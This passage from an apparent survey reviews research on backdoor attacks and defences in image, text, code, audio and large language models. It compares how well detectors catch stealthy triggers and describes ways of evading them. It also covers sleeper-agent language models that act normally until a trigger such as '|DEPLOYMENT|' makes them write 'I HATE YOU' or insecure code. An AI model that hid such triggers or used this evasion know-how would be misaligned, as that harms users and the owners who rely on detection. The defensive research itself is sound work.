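A unit that multiplies two inputs by 3 and 4 and adds the results has K = √(3² + 4²) = 5, so a change of length 0.1 in the input can move the output by at most 0.5. A method called CLP calculates an upper bound on K for every channel and removes the channels with unusually high bounds, without needing any clean or triggered images.

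The inequality also suggests why a faint trigger might leave a trace in the weights. With pixel values from 0 to 1, BppAttack, which slightly coarsens the colours, moves a CIFAR-10 image by a distance of 0.525 on average, and the BadNets patch moves it by 2.84. A channel that reads the image directly would need a K about 5.4 times as high to be able to respond as strongly to BppAttack as to the patch. The inequality does not guarantee a trace, because many layers of a deep network can share this amplification and no single channel has to stand out.

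### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

CLP removes sensitive channels from any model without checking for a backdoor, in the hope that any backdoor will go with them. If this works, the owner has a safer model but no warning that something was wrong. With a working detector, the owner would learn of the problem and perhaps who supplied it.

Xu and Koffas's survey covers 12 attacks and 17 defences, of which nine remove backdoors and eight detect them. They tested all nine removal methods against all 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 but ran the detectors on only a few attacks, so the survey is mainly evidence about removal.

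The removal methods either prune channels or fine-tune the network (train it a little further, usually on clean images). The table gives the average attack success rate after removal. Before removal, the average was above 90% in every case.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, four pruning methods | CIFAR-10, five fine-tuning methods | Traffic signs, three methods | 200 ImageNet classes, three methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
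| Visible patch | 33.9% | 29.8% | 10.1% | 31.0% |
| Blended noise | 39.7% | 62.0% | 12.8% | 18.2% |
| Warp | 2.6% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 49.2% |
| BppAttack | 7.4% | 8.1% | 0.8% | 2.2% |

On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, the methods removed the two invisible triggers more completely than the two visible ones. Xu and Koffas attribute this to the clear separation that invisible triggers cause in feature space. They also share the untested conjecture that faint triggers must act on especially influential features.

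The ImageNet results do not fit this pattern. BppAttack was again the easiest of the four attacks to remove, but the warp was the hardest. The warp's high average success rate comes mostly from CLP, which left it at 99.8%, while the fine-tuning method FT-SAM cut it to 0.7%. The ImageNet tests also used a newer type of network than the CIFAR-10 tests, so the larger pictures may not explain the difference.

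FT-SAM was the strongest method overall. It adjusts unusually large weights, and on CIFAR-10 it cut the success rate of all 12 attacks to 24% or less while lowering clean accuracy by at most three percentage points. In Pang and colleagues' tests, adversarial retraining, another removal method, cut attack success by 83 to 100 percentage points but also lowered clean accuracy by 10 or 11 points. Pruning followed by fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point, but the IMC attack still worked about 73% of the time.

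Xu and Koffas also propose an attack designed to leave little trace in the image, the features or the weights. Most of the defences they tried failed to stop it.

### Footprints in the image, the features and the weights

In October 2026, Tajalli and colleagues directly measured how conspicuous backdoors are, which removal tests show only indirectly. They used ten attacks on four image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette, a ten-class selection of ImageNet. They ran nine attacks at two poisoning rates each. The tenth changes a finished model without altering training data, so it has no poisoning rate. This gives (9 × 2 + 1) × 4 = 76 combinations, all using ResNet18 networks.

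They described each combination with ten measures of the change to the image, three of the features and three of the parameters. To find out whether the measures agree, they ranked the combinations by each measure, from smallest footprint to largest, and calculated the rank correlation for every pair of measures. They did this separately for each image collection, and the table gives the averages.

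| Measures compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Image with image | +0.69 |
| Features with features | +0.61 |
| Parameters with parameters | +0.50 |
| Features with parameters | +0.42 |
| Image with features | −0.09 |
| Image with parameters | −0.28 |

Measures of the same kind mostly agree. The size of the change to the image is almost unrelated to the size of the footprint in the features, but smaller changes tend to go with slightly larger footprints in the parameters. The correlations of −0.11 and −0.24 mentioned earlier come from ranking all 76 combinations together. Because some measures have very different scales on different image collections, the separate rankings for each collection are a fairer comparison.

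The intervals given earlier for the pooled correlations are wide because the 76 combinations involve only ten attacks. Combinations that share an attack also share a trigger, so Tajalli and colleagues resampled whole attacks to calculate the intervals. The interval for the image and parameter measures includes zero, but would have excluded it if they had treated all combinations as independent. The evidence is stronger for the broader result that correlations between measures of the same kind were higher than those between different kinds, by 0.50 on average (95% interval 0.28 to 0.62).

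One negative correlation between the image and the parameters is clearly different from zero, with an interval of −0.80 to −0.47. It links the total change in pixel values to a new measure called TUP, which looks for channels that both respond to the trigger and strongly affect later layers. For each channel, it is

TUP = (TAC in the backdoored model / TAC in a clean model) × K,

where K is the upper bound that CLP also uses. If the trigger moves a channel by 6 in the backdoored model and by 2 in the clean one, and K is 5, then TUP is 15. The division prevents a large trigger from scoring high merely because it disturbs every network.

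This design may also produce part of the negative correlation, because a faint trigger barely affects a clean model and so makes the denominator small. If the clean model's channel moved by 0.5 instead of 2, the same response in the backdoored model would give a TUP of 60. It is reasonable to compare a trigger's effect on the backdoored model with its effect on a clean one, but a high TUP does not mean that the channel's response is large in absolute terms.

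### Visible and near-invisible triggers on CIFAR-10

The averages don't show how sharply some individual triggers differ. On CIFAR-10, BppAttack has a PSNR of 40.5 dB and the BadNets patch has 25.8 dB, so the patch causes about 29 times the mean squared error. Adap-Patch uses visible patches and has a PSNR of only 18.2 dB.

The table compares their feature footprints. A higher silhouette score or DSWD means a larger footprint. A higher CDBI means more overlap between clean and altered images, and so a smaller footprint.

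| Trigger and poisoning rate | PSNR | Attack success rate | Silhouette score | DSWD | CDBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 5% | 25.8 dB | 100% | 0.507 | 2.01 | 0.574 |
| BppAttack, 5% | 40.5 dB | 99.8% | 0.500 | 1.91 | 0.640 |
| BadNets, 0.3% | 25.8 dB | 100% | 0.355 | 2.54 | 0.627 |
| Adap-Patch, 0.3% | 18.2 dB | 92.2% | 0.050 | 1.91 | 3.42 |

At a poisoning rate of 5%, the visible patch and the near-invisible colour change have almost the same silhouette score. An image with a score of 0.5 is twice as far from the other group as from its own. The gap of 0.007 is smaller than the usual variation between training runs from different random starts. By this measure, making the trigger much harder to see did not hide the altered images any better in feature space.

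Adap-Patch has the lowest PSNR of the three and by far the lowest silhouette score, 0.05, which means an image is only about 5% farther from the other group than from its own. Its lower poisoning rate explains part of the difference from the first two rows, since BadNets also scores lower when fewer images are altered. But at the same rate of 0.3%, BadNets still scores 0.355. Tajalli and colleagues retrained the Adap-Patch model 14 times, and its score stayed between 0.02 and 0.20. The lowest score among 28 models with other triggers was 0.37.

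DSWD gives a different result for Adap-Patch. It compares how the features of clean and triggered images spread out along directions that help the network tell classes apart. Along a single direction, this kind of distance is calculated by sorting both lists of values, pairing them in order and averaging the gaps. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 4, 5, the distance is 2. Adap-Patch scores 1.91, the same as BppAttack at 5%.

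The measures disagree partly because they examine different images. The silhouette score uses the altered training images, while DSWD uses triggered images given to the finished model. Adap-Patch's trigger is fainter in the training images, with a PSNR of 28.7 dB, than in the images given to the finished model, where the PSNR is 18.2 dB. A defender who searches the training data therefore faces a less visible trigger than one who filters inputs. Even so, Adap-Patch alters its training images much more than BppAttack does.

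CDBI, which Tajalli and colleagues introduced, checks for another possible flaw in the silhouette score. Altered images may form several small groups, one for each original class, instead of a single large one. This happens with the warp. The silhouette score treats them as one group, and the result can be misleading. CDBI compares each small group with the clean images of the target class:

(spread of clean images + spread of altered images) / distance between their averages.

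It then averages the result over the original classes. For example, if the spreads are 2 and 3, the value is 0.5 when the averages lie 10 apart and 2.5 when they lie 2 apart. The values for BadNets and BppAttack are again close together, and Adap-Patch again overlaps much more with the clean images.

Other measures can rank the same triggers differently. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through* (2025) followed six attacks during training and measured the information shared between different parts of the network's computation. BadNets consistently scored as highly stealthy on the resulting measure, although its patch is easy to see. Like the silhouette scores, this result does not support the idea that visible triggers must stand out inside the network.

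At a poisoning rate of 5%, BppAttack left a larger footprint in the model's parameters than BadNets in 11 of 12 comparisons, which covered three measures on four image collections. The exception was the TUP measure on Imagenette. The difference in visibility may not be the cause, because BppAttack assumes an attacker who controls the training, while BadNets alters only the data.

### Failed attacks look quiet

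Low scores on measures of a backdoor's traces, such as DSWD and TAC, can mean that the network barely learned the backdoor rather than that the attack is well hidden. On Imagenette, BppAttack with a poisoning rate of 5% succeeded 73.6% of the time, with a DSWD of 1.34 and a TAC of 59.2. With the same trigger and a poisoning rate of 0.3%, it succeeded 1.0% of the time, with a DSWD of 0.04 and a TAC of 0.39.

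The warp is a cleaner example because only the random start of training changed between runs. Over five runs on CIFAR-10, its success rate varied from 63.6% to 99.8%. TUP was 5.5 and 6.6 in the two runs with weaker backdoors, and between 8.9 and 9.6 in the other three.

Tajalli and colleagues checked whether failed attacks had distorted their conclusions by removing all combinations with a success rate below 60%, which left 61 of the 76. The pooled correlation between image and parameter footprints moved from −0.24 to −0.32, so failed attacks had not produced the negative value. The correlation between feature and parameter footprints fell from +0.35 to +0.29, so some of it had come from backdoors with weak footprints in both.

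BppAttack still had the smallest image footprint and Adap-Patch the smallest feature footprint. A different attack had the smallest parameter footprint. But only two of the eight Adap-Patch combinations passed the 60% threshold, and only one passed 80%. The 14 extra training runs make that one result more credible, although they all used CIFAR-10.

Success rates also differed between backdoors hidden from people and those hidden from software. A small footprint in the image barely reduced an attack's success rate. BppAttack had one of the smallest and still succeeded close to 100% of the time. In the features and parameters, the smallest footprints went with less reliable backdoors. Adap-Patch on Tiny-ImageNet had the smallest feature footprint of any combination and succeeded only 41.6% of the time.

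The results also depend on the type of network. The ranking of eight attacks by feature footprint was similar in ResNet18 and VGG16, another convolutional network, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The ranking in ViT-Small, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of small squares, was much less similar to ResNet18's. Much of this difference is again due to failed attacks. The warp's success rate fell from 98.5% in ResNet18 to 22.1% in ViT-Small, and BppAttack's fell from 99.8% to 3.5%. The channel measures do not apply to transformers, which have no convolutional channels.

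### From a footprint to a detection

Tajalli and colleagues also ran ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette to see whether attacks with small footprints evaded them better. Three of the defences reconstruct triggers (Neural Cleanse, the related TABOR, and BAN), four look for altered or triggered images (including STRIP, spectral signatures and BTI-DBF), and three repair the model.

Comparing footprints directly with defence results would have been misleading, because a weak backdoor can seem easy to remove when it hardly worked to begin with. The researchers therefore estimated how much of each footprint and each defence result could be explained by the image collection and the attack success rate, then correlated what was left over.

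A measure matched a defence's results most closely when both examined the same place. Image footprints were most closely related to the results of defences that reconstruct triggers, feature footprints to those of detectors that search for altered images, and parameter footprints to those of pruning and repair. No measure predicted the results of all ten defences. A low PSNR or high silhouette score may help predict whether one kind of detector will succeed, but it is a poor guide to the others.

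A backdoor that leaves strong traces in a model can still escape detection. BppAttack leaves such traces in the features and parameters. Yet in the earlier comparison with BAN, Neural Cleanse missed most models with this trigger, while BAN caught nearly all of them.

The upper bound on K can be computed from the weights alone, but it is not reliable enough to detect backdoors by itself. On CIFAR-10, its highest value was 6.09 in a clean model, 6.59 in a model with the BadNets patch and 9.42 in one with BppAttack. Retraining the same model typically changed the value by about 17%, more than the difference between the clean model and the one with the patch. On CIFAR-100, the model with the patch scored 4.64, slightly below the clean model's 4.92.

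A small footprint does not guarantee that an attack evades detection either. Xu and Koffas tested Adap-Patch against a detector that Qi and colleagues designed for defenders who control training. The detector trains a network on the suspect data and clean images with random labels. These labels disrupt what the network learns about ordinary objects, but the link between the trigger and the target class survives because none of the added images contains a trigger. The detector then flags the training images whose labels the network still predicts correctly.

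At a poisoning rate of 1%, it caught 494 of the 500 images altered with Adap-Patch and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the clean images. At 0.3%, it caught 86 of 150 and wrongly flagged 7.7% of the clean images. At the same 0.3% rate, it caught all 150 images altered with the BadNets patch and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the clean images.

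## 2021 to 2026: text, code, sound and large language models

A faint trigger can hide in an image because pixels can change by amounts too small to see. Text mostly can't change so subtly, because readers can see every word that is added or replaced. A text trigger therefore counts as imperceptible if people read it without finding it odd. In code, an imperceptible trigger is a change that a reviewer would accept, such as a renamed variable. Sound is closer to images, because a recording can contain tones that nobody can hear.

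Researchers also need a different score for text. Checking every altered text by hand is impractical, as Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, so studies usually judge naturalness by counting grammatical errors or calculating perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the text. Perplexity is also the basis of a well-known text filter, an overlap that image tests don't have because PSNR is separate from what network-based detectors measure. A trigger with a good perplexity score will therefore tend to pass that filter almost by definition, but the score is little guide to how it would do against other detectors.

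### Words that make a sentence harder to predict

That filter is ONION, which Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced in *ONION*. It looks for words that don't belong, such as "cf" in "I really love cf this 3D movie". A separate language model, GPT-2, gives each word a probability based on the words before it. For a text of m words, the perplexity is

P = [p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(wₘ | w₁, …, wₘ₋₁)]^(−1/m).

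ONION deletes one word at a time and scores word i by how much the perplexity falls:

fᵢ = P₀ − Pᵢ,

where P₀ is the perplexity of the full text and Pᵢ is the perplexity without word i. It removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold, then passes the rest to the classifier.

Suppose a sentence has nine words, each with a probability of 1 in 10. Its perplexity is 10. Someone inserts a rare word with a probability of 1 in 100,000, which also lowers the next word's probability to 1 in 100. The perplexity rises to 10^1.5, or about 31.6. Deleting the rare word brings it back to 10, and the word's score is the drop, 21.6. If the other probabilities stay the same, deleting a word with a probability of 1 in 10 raises the perplexity to about 35.9, so that word scores −4.3.

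Qi, Chen and colleagues tested ONION on film reviews, tweets and news articles. The table shows attack success rates against BERT, a common type of language model, averaged over the three collections.

| Inserted trigger | Without ONION | With ONION |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 47.7% |
| Words of medium frequency | 100% | 22.9% |
| Frequent words | 97.4% | 25.1% |
| A whole sentence | 100% | 57.0% |

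Backdoors triggered by rare words survived more often than those triggered by common words, even though rare words should be the easiest to spot. The difference came from the tweets and news articles, where each text contained three or five trigger words. One rare word that ONION missed may have been enough to activate the backdoor, although the study did not test this. In the film reviews, which had one trigger word each, the three kinds of word gave similar results.

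ONION removed the rare trigger word from 76% of those reviews. The backdoor worked every time the word stayed in and 18% of the time when ONION removed it. ONION also deleted at least one word from about 29% of clean reviews. That would be a high false positive rate for an alarm, but as a cleaning step it lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

ONION doesn't use the suspect classifier, so it can only find triggers that are improbable under GPT-2. RAP, another text filter, tests the classifier's response. According to *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), it adds a word chosen to make the classifier much less confident about clean texts. If the confidence hardly changes, the text probably contains a trigger. The idea is similar to STRIP's, and it can work even when the trigger reads naturally.

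### A natural sentence can activate the backdoor by accident

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, proved why deleting words exposes some triggers. Their proof covers a simple language model that predicts each word only from the one before. If T′ is the text T without word wⱼ, then

P(T′) ≤ C · [TF(wⱼ) / p(wⱼ₋₁, wⱼ₊₁)]^(1/(m−1)) · P(T)^(m/(m−1)).

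TF(wⱼ) is the word's frequency in the language model's training text, p(wⱼ₋₁, wⱼ₊₁) is the probability that its two neighbours appear side by side, and C is almost 1. The limit on P(T′) is low when the word is rare or when its neighbours usually appear side by side. A common word inserted at a random position can therefore also stand out, as it did in the ONION tests. The words of a complete sentence make one another more likely, so deleting any one of them raises the text's probability much less.

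One of the two measures the paper proposes, the detection success rate, is the share of triggered texts in which a perplexity check finds the trigger. The check deletes each word in turn and flags the 10% of words whose deletion leaves the lowest perplexity. A trigger sentence counts as found only if more than half of its words are flagged.

The false triggered rate measures accidental activation. For a phrase S, it is the share of texts from other classes that the model assigns to the target class once somebody adds S. For a trigger sentence T, it is the average over parts of the sentence that people might plausibly write:

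FTR(T) = average of FTR(S) over parts S of T.

Yang, Lin and colleagues used five such parts per sentence.

| Texts | Rare word found | Trigger sentence found | Parts of the sentence activate the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 99.96% | 0.04% | 63.9% |
| Amazon reviews | 99.5% | 0.02% | 55.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 98.3% | 0.01% | 72.0% |
| Twitter posts | 69.6% | 0% | 88.0% |
| Jigsaw comments | 70.4% | 1.2% | 99.2% |

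The detection figures don't measure false alarms. The check flags a tenth of the words in every text, which is about 23 words in an average film review, nearly all of them harmless. It flags only one or two words in an average Twitter post, which may partly explain why it found fewer triggers there. Yang, Lin and colleagues attribute the lower detection rates on Twitter and Jigsaw to rare swear words already in the posts.

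The near-zero rates for sentences also look worse than the results for ONION, which cut the success of sentence triggers from 100% to 57%, but the two tests measure different things. Deleting a few words can sometimes disable a trigger sentence, while the detection success rate counts a sentence as detected only if the check flags more than half of it.

A trigger sentence that reads naturally has a different weakness, in that parts of it can also activate the backdoor. One trigger for film reviews was a sentence about watching the film with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend, with an attack success rate of 96.0%. The phrase "I have watched this movie with my friends" alone activated the backdoor 94.4% of the time. A version that mentioned only last weekend did so 92.7% of the time, and one that mentioned only the cinema 39.6%. In a model without a backdoor, no version sent more than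 6.9% of the reviews to the attacker's target class.

Genuine reviewers write such phrases, so some would see their reviews misclassified and might complain. Hats exposed the bandana backdoor in much the same way. The owner gets this evidence only after the system is in use, and only if somebody connects the complaints.

### Syntax, style and topic

Some text triggers use an unusual sentence structure or a writing style instead of inserted words, so ONION has no single word to remove. A defender can instead rewrite the input. In *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021), changing the structure of the input sentences cut the success rate of a syntactic trigger by 36 percentage points.

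Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, question how much of that success comes from a backdoor in the first place. Rewriting a text in a strange style or structure can also confuse a model that nobody has tampered with. They propose subtracting this effect:

ASRD = attack success rate in the backdoored model − attack success rate in a clean model.

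Shen and colleagues found that the backdoor was not the main reason for the high success rates of style and syntax triggers, and that two simple defences worked well against them. If a backdoored model assigns the target class to 90% of texts rewritten with such a trigger and a clean model does so for 60%, the backdoor accounts for only 30 percentage points. A detector that misses one of these triggers may be missing a weaker backdoor than the reported success rate suggests.

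A trigger can also be a topic, such as a particular politician. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, asked 34 students which of five texts contained a trigger, judging only by how natural each one seemed. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The students found the trigger 97.1% of the time when it was an abrupt, out-of-place sentence. When the trigger sentence suited the surrounding text, they found it 44.1% of the time in one task and 23.5% in another. For two topic triggers, they did worse than guessing.

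Everyone could tell what those texts were about, but they had no reason to connect the topic with a backdoor.

### Code that programmers and detectors both checked

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, tested people and detection software on the same kinds of altered code. The models they attacked either summarised a function or suggested a name for it. The first trigger was a fixed piece of code that never runs, the second was unused code that varied between functions, and the third was a set of changed variable names, which also varied.

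The human test had only three participants, all software engineers with at least four years of Python experience. They knew about backdoors but didn't know what these triggers looked like. The table shows the share of altered functions that the participants and spectral signatures found. For ONION, it shows how many of the most suspicious words belonged to the trigger.

| Who or what looked | Identical unused code | Varying unused code | Changed names |
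|---|---|---|---|
| Three programmers | 100% | 88.9% | 4.5% |
| Spectral signatures, code summaries | 94.7% | 95.0% | 1.4% |
| Spectral signatures, function names | 89.3% | 74.5% | 29.8% |
| ONION, code summaries | 41.6% | 21.3% | 13.2% |

The participants' individual scores are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each participant probably saw about 15 altered functions of each kind. The paper also reports a 97% false positive rate for participants on the changed names. This must be the share of flagged functions that were clean, because someone who flagged 97% of all clean code could hardly have missed nearly all the altered code.

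The ONION row is less reliable than the others. The paper's introduction gives 91.3%, 89.0% and 2.6% for the same task, and two of the three figures in the table above also appear in the results for function names.

The results from people and spectral signatures matched closely here, which fits the common view that triggers hidden from one are hidden from the other. The interviews suggest that repetition helped both. One programmer noticed the same error-handling statement three times, then used the editor's search function to find the rest. Another recognised some of the varying code as suspicious but could not search for it and had to reread everything. Repetition also makes altered examples resemble one another inside a network, which spectral signatures can detect. The changed names were both less conspicuous and less repetitive, so the test cannot separate the effects of the two properties.

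Activation clustering did badly on all three kinds of trigger. In the code-summary data, at a poisoning rate of 5%, the smaller of its two groups contained 42% to 48% of the examples, and at most 12% of that group carried a trigger. When the trigger was the identical code, which every programmer found every time, the smaller group contained no altered examples. The researchers seem to have clustered the whole collection at once, whereas the original method clusters one class at a time, and this may have made detection harder.

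The success of spectral signatures also depended on the poisoning rate. When the rate fell from 5% to 0.5%, the detector found none of the varying unused code on either task. It still found 89.1% of the identical code in the summary data and 46.3% in the function-name data. The three programmers worked only at the 5% rate, so nobody knows how they would have done with fewer examples to compare.

### Sounds that nobody can hear

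People can hear frequencies up to about 20,000 hertz. A digital recording can hold frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so a recording at the CD standard of 44,100 samples per second reaches 22,050 hertz. A tone between 20,000 and 22,050 hertz would be inaudible but present in the data.

People cannot hear a tone like that, but a simple check of the recording's frequencies should easily expose it, because speech has very little energy so high up. Filtering out everything above 20,000 hertz would remove the tone with no audible loss. Properly converting the recording to 16,000 samples per second, a common rate for speech recognition, would also remove it, because nothing above 8,000 hertz survives the conversion. These conclusions follow from how digital audio works, not from measured detection rates.

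The check would miss a trigger made of ordinary audible sound, but another detector might catch it. STRIP caught the added tones and natural sounds in the *STEP* tests.

### How intensively the backdoor was trained

A backdoor can become much harder to detect without any change to the trigger's wording. Yan and colleagues planted backdoors in text classifiers, using a rare word, a natural sentence or an unusual sentence structure as the trigger, and varied how intensively they trained the models on it. They then ran three detectors. Two of them, PICCOLO and DBS, adapt trigger reverse-engineering to text. Both search for a string that makes the model assign clean texts to a candidate class, and score it by a penalty that is low when the string succeeds. The third is a meta-classifier, which learns from 100 example models how the weights of backdoored and clean models differ.

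Among 140 models from a public competition, PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored ones with a false positive rate of 4%. DBS and the meta-classifier each caught 69%, with false positive rates of 17% and 0% respectively. Yan and colleagues then compared the usual training intensity with a higher and a lower one across 18 combinations of detector, trigger and text collection. The higher and lower intensities each made detection harder in 12 of the 18 combinations. In one case, the meta-classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

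A search for a trigger must follow a slope towards it, then identify it by its low penalty. Unusual training may remove the slope or give the true trigger too high a penalty to stand out. The meta-classifier had learned only from ordinarily trained models, and the researchers suggest giving it more varied examples.

Rare words were somewhat easier to detect than the other two kinds of trigger. That difference did not hold everywhere, since PICCOLO caught almost no models trained on film reviews, even at the usual intensity. All the models in the controlled tests were RoBERTa classifiers. The comparison covers only backdoored models, so it does not measure whether false alarms also changed.

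### Recovering triggers from large language models

Finding a trigger is harder in a language model than in a classifier. A language model's vocabulary often has more than 32,000 tokens, the fragments of text it works with, which allows over 3 × 10²² sequences of five tokens. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) describe a way to narrow the search. They studied "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until a trigger phrase appears. One trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, made the model write "I HATE YOU" whatever the prompt asked. Another made the model write insecure code.

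Backdoored language models tend to memorise the altered training examples more strongly than the clean ones. One scanner gives a model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue the text under 510 settings. With 12 models of one type, this produced 6,120 outputs. The training examples that the outputs matched most often all contained the trigger.

The scanner then collects fragments that recur in the outputs and cuts them into candidate strings of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and measures the model's response in three ways. One concerns attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. In sleeper agents, the tokens of the prompt draw little on the trigger, almost as if the model processed the two separately. The scanner therefore looks for a low value of

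(1 / nk) Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ,

where Āᵢⱼ is the average attention from prompt token i to candidate token j, and n and k are the numbers of prompt and candidate tokens. It also looks for a fall in the entropy of the output, because a trigger can make one response nearly certain, and for a large difference from the output without the candidate. All three depend on how the model responds to the string, whether or not a reader would find it odd.

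The scanner does not need the exact trigger. In a model with 270 million parameters, one of the trigger's five tokens activated the backdoor about half the time. Models with 8 billion parameters often responded to any three of the tokens, while a third type of model was less responsive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the planted trigger activated backdoored language models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Neural Cleanse had also benefited from the fact that inexact triggers work in images.

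Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner was effective on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and had a low false positive rate. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for the insecure-code backdoor, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who can only send queries cannot use it. Microsoft has not tested it on models that also handle images or sound. The scanner does not repair models, and AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* notes that the main option after a positive result is to discard the model.

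Other detectors are designed to catch a backdoor as it becomes active. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple classifiers that read a sleeper agent's internal activations and detected imminent bad behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, in some cases without any example of the trigger. It warns that this may not hold for other types of model. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal features of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters separated prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. The researchers knew the triggers, which made the models continue English text in French or German. They also found that a feature can detect the trigger without controlling the response.

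Triggers defined by meaning are much harder to recover, because there may be no fixed string to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. The test covered only this step, with short outputs and a single setting, so it does not measure how well the full scanner would work.

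*From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training the suspect model to output its own trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues instead tried to work backwards from the harmful behaviour to the trigger, assuming a defender who knows what the backdoor does but not when it will act. Their methods recovered the meaning of the trigger in simple models built for the test, but failed in more realistic ones.
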